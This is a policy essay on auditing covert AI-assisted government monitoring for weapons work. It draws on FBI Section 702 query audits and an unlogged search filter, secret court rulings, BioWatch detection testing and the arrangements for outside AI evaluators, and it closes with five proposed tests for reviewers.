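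When classified information is leaked to the press, the source takes most of the risk. US law gives leakers no public-interest defence, even if the information reveals a crime. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, helped a Pentagon inspector general examine a wasteful surveillance project and later spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act in 2010, but their case collapsed and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. Pressure on reporters has also grown. In 2025 the Justice Department relaxed its limits on seizing their records, and in January 2026 the FBI searched a *Washington Post* reporter's home during a leak investigation.

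Some technical details about weapons should stay secret. In 1979 a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. A reporter covering AI monitoring usually doesn't need to publish an agency's list of suspicious questions to explain that the agency is reading too many people's conversations. But an inspector is still needed to work out an error rate or check whether the agency has fixed a fault, because a reporter can't do either from one leaked document.

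### Outside reviewers and OpenAI's offer

A developer can also let outsiders in before anything goes wrong. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in "An update on independent evaluators" that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. The arrangement resembles the resident auditors that Wasil and colleagues proposed, except that Anthropic chose to invite METR and could presumably end the access. METR examines the risks from models rather than government surveillance, and its staff couldn't read classified orders without clearances. But an agency could adopt a similar arrangement for its own monitoring, with cleared reviewers who can investigate freely and publish conclusions that the agency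 can't veto.

OpenAI has offered to help the official overseers instead. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), it promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products. It also plans to work with oversight bodies on tools that would let reviewers examine the inputs and outputs of an AI-assisted decision and the other software the model used. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible. OpenAI says it should not itself oversee the government, so its role would be narrower than the one Deeks would give it.

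Inspectors need the help, because few of them can reconstruct how a model analysed thousands of conversations. But $5 million is half of the US testing centre's small annual budget, and OpenAI is offering it to oversight bodies across democracies. Credits are also worth less than cash to an inspector who would prefer a competitor's model.

The conflict of interest is serious because OpenAI sells AI to the Pentagon. An inspector might use an OpenAI model to find out whether an agency misused another OpenAI model, and both models could miss the same mistake. The company would also benefit if the review concluded that its product had worked well. Even if OpenAI never sees the evidence, its support staff may learn which problems the inspectors are investigating. An office that relies on free tools may hesitate to publish a critical report just before it needs more credits.

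Oversight bodies could accept the general training, which is useful whichever model they later choose, but they should pay for the tools they use in investigations. US agencies generally need Congress's permission to accept gifts anyway. With their own budget, inspectors could buy models from at least two companies, run them on their own secure computers, and avoid relying solely on a supplier's model to judge that supplier's work.

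## Testing whether the review works

A monitoring programme can break its rules even when judges, inspectors and legislators oversee it, and it may never find a weapon even if it follows them all. No public record shows how well anyone reviews covert monitoring of AI for weapons work, so the best evidence comes from a different kind of surveillance, the FBI's queries of messages collected under Section 702. Several bodies have checked these queries over the years, and much of what they found is public.

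FBI queries are only an analogy for AI monitoring. An FBI agent running a query usually has a person in mind and searches messages the government already holds, for any kind of national security case, whereas an AI classifier scans everyone's conversations to find people nobody suspected. But in both cases officials look through private conversations in secret, and reviewers rely on software to learn what those officials did.

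### The FBI's searches for Americans

An FBI agent's query must be meant to find foreign intelligence and be reasonably likely to do so. The agent must also have specific facts to support the search and word it narrowly enough to avoid bringing up unrelated messages. The Justice Department inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) reports that the department's lawyers found no significant problems for several years after 2008. From about 2016 they found more and more, partly because agents could search for thousands of names at once with a single justification. One such search covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

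| Period | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly 2020 and 2021 | Improper queries | More than 278,000 |
| 2023 | All queries about US persons | 57,094 |
| 2024 | All queries about US persons | 5,518 |
| 2025 | All queries about US persons | 7,413 |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Queries about US persons that the department's lawyers checked | 9,089, of which 127 broke the rules |

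Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill* traces the first figure to a FISC opinion from April 2022 that became public a year later. Newsday (2025) reported the figures for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 figure comes from an FBI letter to Congress, described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

The first figure counts only improper queries, while the next three count all queries about US persons. The last total is higher than the figures for 2024 and 2025, probably in part because it can count repeated searches for the same term, which the annual figures leave out. The decline began well before Congress tightened the law in 2024. Klein puts the number of queries about US persons in 2021 at nearly 4 million.

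The 127 violations among 9,089 queries give a compliance rate of 98.6%. A 2026 report by staff of the PCLOB, which had lost its quorum, put the rate at 98.5%, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA*. Most of the violations the inspector general lists were fairly minor. Agents mistyped a search term in 37 cases and forgot to apply a limit, such as a date range, in 13. About 50 more searches met the main standard but lacked a lawyer's approval. Only 18 failed because the agent didn't have enough facts to justify the search. A typing error can still bring up a stranger's messages, but it is much less worrying than a search for 19,000 political donors.

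A high compliance rate doesn't show that agents are choosing their targets wisely. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that PCLOB staff counted 839 "sensitive" searches in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. These searches concerned people such as journalists, elected officials and candidates. Even if every search had the right approvals, a reviewer would want to know why the number rose so much.

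### What reduced the violations

The inspector general attributes much of the improvement to a software change. Until 2021, FBI systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the agent excluded it, so many agents searched it without realising. After the FBI reversed the default, the FISC noted a "precipitous decline" in queries about US persons over the next three months and could find no other apparent explanation.

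FBI batch queries produced tens of thousands of violations from 2019 to 2021. The FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches in 2021 and for all batches in 2023. After the 2023 change, Justice Department lawyers found only two batch queries that failed the main standard. A 2024 law then required a supervisor or lawyer to approve every query about a US person, and the FBI chose to let only lawyers approve them.

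A third reform, the written justification, took several attempts. In 2018 the FISC criticised the FBI for not making agents record why they were searching for an American. The FBI responded with a menu of ready-made reasons. The court doubted that choosing one counted as giving facts, so in 2021 the FBI made agents write their own explanation before they could open the results. Some agents found ways to read the results without writing anything. In 2023 the FBI changed the software to require the explanation before a search would run. The share of checked queries that failed the main standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, and to under 1% in the year after the 2024 law.

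The inspector general didn't try to measure how much each reform contributed, because the FBI had introduced so many within a few years. The review covered only one year under the new law, which the inspector general considered too short a period to conclude that the problems were over. PCLOB staff inferred that the legal and administrative changes had deterred unnecessary queries.

Both reports also raise the possibility that part of the decline comes from agents avoiding searches they ought to make. Witnesses told the inspector general that some agents talked about "FISA jail", meaning the suspensions and retraining that can follow an improper query. The risk of serious punishment was low, but agents who feared it may not have known that. The FBI found negligence in six of the more than 800 matters it had decided by November 2024.

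In weapons work, a missed search could have very serious consequences. Klein cites queries that helped prevent the possible illegal transfer of technology that could be used to produce biological weapons. If an agent had been too nervous to run them, the FBI's compliance rate would have looked just as good. Reviewers could check for missed searches by sampling closed investigations and looking for cases where the agent had good grounds for a search but never made one.

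The review also found that the FBI kept no record of the search requests it turned down. Paul Abbate, who as deputy director had to approve the most sensitive searches, said he had refused several, but without a record the inspector general couldn't examine them. An AI monitoring programme should log refusals so that reviewers can spot an approver who never refuses requests and may not be reading them.

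### The searches missing from the log

Three offices checked the FBI's queries about Americans, but all three were likely to miss a search that wasn't in the FBI's logs. Justice Department lawyers reviewed every query that the FBI had labelled as being about an American. They worked from logs that the FBI sent them each week and could not access its search systems themselves. The FBI's own auditors reviewed the same queries, using data from the same systems. The inspector general reviewed the system as a whole but relied on the lawyers' judgement of each query.

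The audits didn't cover every search. After running a query, an FBI agent could filter the results for particular people who had communicated with a foreign target, including Americans. The FBI didn't originally count this as a new query, so the agent didn't need a lawyer's approval or a written reason, and the search was left out of the audits and annual totals. An agent could therefore start with a permitted search about a foreigner and end up reading one American's messages without leaving any record of a query about that American.

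Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026), which summarises reporting by Wired, says the Justice Department told the FISC about this "participants filter" in February 2025. The FBI switched it off in March and restored it after making changes the department approved. The inspector general says the department's own lawyers identified the concern, so one layer of review eventually worked. But the filter had been available for most of the year that the 98.6% figure describes, and that figure covers only the queries the FBI logged.

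Nobody has published the number of filter searches, but even a modest number could noticeably lower the compliance rate. Suppose agents used the filter 1,000 times that year to pick out Americans, without a lawyer's approval. Adding those searches to the 9,089 logged queries would lower the rate from 98.6% to about 89%.

On 17 March 2026 the FISC ruled on filters more broadly. The ruling is secret, so the public knows about it from press reports and members of Congress. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* cites a New York Times report that the court treated narrowing results to one American's messages as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The court still approved another year of collection. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026), also relying on the Times, reported that the ruling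 applied to the CIA and the NSA as well as the FBI. According to the Times, the Justice Department was appealing. The outcome isn't public.

Eight days after the ruling, the government issued a fact sheet that credited the FBI with 98.9% compliance. Wired found that none of the seven fact sheets on Section 702 issued that month mentioned the court's findings. The percentage left out some searches, but a reader of the fact sheets would have had no reason to suspect that.

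The law gave the government 180 days to declassify the ruling or publish an unclassified summary of its legal conclusions. The leaders of the Senate intelligence committee wrote that they expected its release within 15 days, to inform the debate on renewing Section 702 (letter published by Senator Wyden's office in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026). In July Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, told senators in writing that he expected to meet the legal deadline. The deadline passed on 13 September without a release. Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff demanded an explanation by 6 November, and on 24 November the privacy group EPIC sued for the ruling under the Freedom of Information Act. By then it was 72 days overdue (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*). The government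 appears not to have released it by early December. Since the law allows a summary, the need to protect intelligence sources doesn't fully explain the delay.

### Two readings of the filter problem

In the more favourable account, officials disagreed about a definition and then fixed the problem. According to the Volokh Conspiracy's summary of the PCLOB staff report, officials hadn't considered using the filter a separate query because it only narrowed results the agent had already retrieved. The Justice Department later concluded that it was a separate query, and the FBI now records and restricts each use as though it were several queries. Klein adds that the FBI receives data on only about 3% of Section 702 targets and that nobody has documented intentional abuse of the programme. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the FBI's queries were over 99% compliant and that it had introduced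 a continuous double audit.

Critics think the missing records undermine those percentages. Goitein told the Senate that the number of searches made with the filter and the share that broke the rules remain unknown. Demand Progress (2026), a group that campaigns for surveillance reform, says the government didn't preserve an audit trail, so the public will probably never fully understand what happened. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct and argues that all three agencies were retrieving Americans' private messages without following the rules for queries.

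The two sides also disagree about whether the problem is over. PCLOB staff say the FBI has brought its filter under control, while Senator Wyden's office says in a letter that the administration has not fixed the major problems the court found. Both could be right if the staff were describing the FBI's original filter and Wyden was describing the wider set of tools in the March ruling, but only the ruling could settle this.

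The favourable account of how the problem began is plausible, since a programmer adding a menu to an old search system could easily fail to see that it created a new kind of search. The compliance rate is still incomplete, because the critics are right that nobody can calculate a violation rate for searches that left no record. But the lack of records isn't evidence that agents abused the filter.

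### Wyden's other warning

Some reports have confused the March ruling with another secret about Section 702. The other secret, according to Wyden, is a legal interpretation that several administrations have relied on and that affects Americans' privacy. In a March speech quoted in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026), he said he had asked various administrations for years to declassify the matter, and that all had refused except the current one, which hadn't yet answered. Sources told Mother Jones that his warning concerns a different classified opinion. In April, Wyden described the two matters separately on the Senate floor (Congressional Record, 2026). Representative Thomas Massie also said he had read both the court's opinion and a letter from Wyden about the interpretation.

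This second matter still appears to be secret. Outsiders can't judge how serious it is, but Wyden has been right before. Goitein told Mother Jones that Wyden warned of a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act two years before Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

A secret interpretation of the law can make an audit misleading even when the log is complete. An auditor could see every search, check each one against the government's secret reading of the law and truthfully report that all of them complied. The public would take this to mean that agents had followed the law as published. Auditors of AI monitoring should therefore state which rules they applied, and an inspector general should confirm that no secret interpretation changes what those rules mean.

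### How much an audit can prove

Suppose an inspector picks 300 entries at random from a log and finds no violations. If 1% of the entries were violations, the chance of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The inspector can therefore be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%. A quick way to get this limit is to divide three by the number of entries checked.

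In a log with a million entries, a violation rate just under 1% would mean nearly 10,000 violations. To show that the rate was below one in 10,000, the inspector would need to check about 30,000 entries without finding any violations. These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every violation. If the inspector notices only half of them, a sample large enough to rule out rates above 1% can rule out only rates above about 2%.

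The Justice Department's lawyers checked a random sample of 498 queries that the FBI had labelled as not concerning US persons, and found four violations. That is a rate of 0.8%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%. Two of the four were queries about US persons that agents had mislabelled. The lawyers would have missed both if they had checked only queries labelled as concerning US persons.

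Finding no violations can be suspicious. The FBI once reported that over three months it had made no searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime. The FISC replied that this "strains credulity".

Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers each catch half of all violations, the share they all miss is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. But if 30% of violations never enter the log they share, the reviewers miss all of those plus 12.5% of the other 70%, or about 39% in total.

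| Situation | Violations missed |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers, complete log | 12.5% |
| Three reviewers, 30% of violations unlogged | 39% |
| Four reviewers, 30% unlogged | 34% |
| Three reviewers, 10% unlogged | 21% |
| Three reviewers who all miss the same cases, complete log | 50% |

Adding a fourth reviewer helps much less than improving the log. If 30% of violations are unlogged, reviewers will miss at least 30% of violations, however many reviewers there are. These percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones for the FBI, but they suggest that a government that can fund either another oversight office or an engineer to look for missing records should usually hire the engineer first.

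Two reviewers can also estimate how many violations they have both missed. If one finds 40 violations, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, the second reviewer has found half of the first one's cases. If that reviewer also found half of all violations, there are about 60 in total. Together the two have found 50, so about ten remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to notice the same obvious cases, and it can't include violations that are missing from the log.

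### BioWatch and the question of detection

The FBI reviews mostly checked whether agents followed the rules and were not designed to show whether a monitoring programme would find a weapon. US auditors have asked that question about BioWatch, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2003 to detect biological attacks by sampling the air in more than 30 cities. Staff typically collect filters from the samplers once a day, and laboratories test them for the DNA of certain dangerous organisms. A result can arrive 12 to 36 hours after a release, which may still leave time to treat people before they fall ill.

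In October 2015 the GAO reported that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information on whether BioWatch could detect an attack. Officials said it could detect a catastrophic attack, which they defined as one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties. But the department had never set technical performance requirements based on that aim, so it couldn't tell whether its test results were good enough. It also couldn't release live pathogens in a city, so it relied on tests in chambers and on harmless substitutes. The GAO warned that this limited how far the results applied to real conditions.

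From 2003 to 2014, BioWatch reported 149 detections, about one a month, and none was linked to an attack. Officials objected when people called these false alarms, because the laboratories had found real DNA, often from organisms that occur naturally. That distinction matters to a scientist improving the test, but much less to a mayor deciding whether to close a railway station. An AI classifier will have a similar problem when it correctly recognises a question about anthrax from a vet.

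The 149 detections don't show how often BioWatch would miss an attack, because there was no known attack in those cities for it to miss. Covert monitoring of AI may also run for years without a known weapons project to test it against. If it finds no weapons projects, officials can say there were none or that the monitoring deterred them, while critics can say it doesn't work.

The GAO's work on BioWatch did influence decisions. In 2012 it criticised the department for pursuing an automated version, estimated to cost up to $5.8 billion, without properly establishing the need for it or comparing alternatives. The department did more analysis and cancelled the purchase in 2014. In 2015 the GAO recommended against further upgrades until the department knew what the existing system could do. The department later planned to replace BioWatch, and the GAO reported in 2021 that pollen, soil and diesel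 exhaust could set off the kind of sensor it was considering.

AI monitoring is easier to test than BioWatch, because testers can write a realistic conversation about a weapon and keep it on a classified system without endangering anyone. An agency therefore has less excuse for starting to monitor without a performance requirement. It might, for example, require the system to detect, within three days, at least 80% of test cases in which a trained biologist spreads a disguised project over ten conversations. The agency should set the requirement before it sees the test results.

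### Five tests for AI monitoring

An inspector general or another outside reviewer could run these tests every year:

1. Plant cases for both the analysts and their reviewers. Besides disguised weapons projects, these should include violations, such as a test analyst opening a conversation for a poor reason, to find out whether anyone notices. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted violations, they probably miss fewer than 5% of similar ones, though they could still do badly on a kind of violation that nobody thought to plant.

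2. Search for access that the log doesn't record. An engineer with an ordinary analyst's account should try every menu, filter and AI tool that can bring up a person's messages, then check whether each action left an entry. This would probably have exposed the FBI's filter. The engineer should also compare the log with the storage system's own record of the files it delivered, and repeat both checks after every major software update.

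3. Measure the error rates separately. The share of flags that are false, the share of planted weapons cases that the system misses and the share of searches that break the rules can each be good while another is terrible. Every published rate should come with the number of records checked, the dates and a list of any tools that the audit left out.

4. Test whether the reviewers are independent. Two teams should examine the same 500 records without seeing each other's conclusions, and an outside official should compare their lists. At least one team should get its records directly from the system, and neither should depend on the programme's managers for money or promotion.

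5. Look for evidence that findings changed what people do. Six months after a reviewer reports a fault, someone should take a new sample and compare the violation rate with the old one. They should also check that analysts haven't simply stopped making justified searches. A change like the FBI's new default setting, followed within months by a steep fall in searches, is good evidence.
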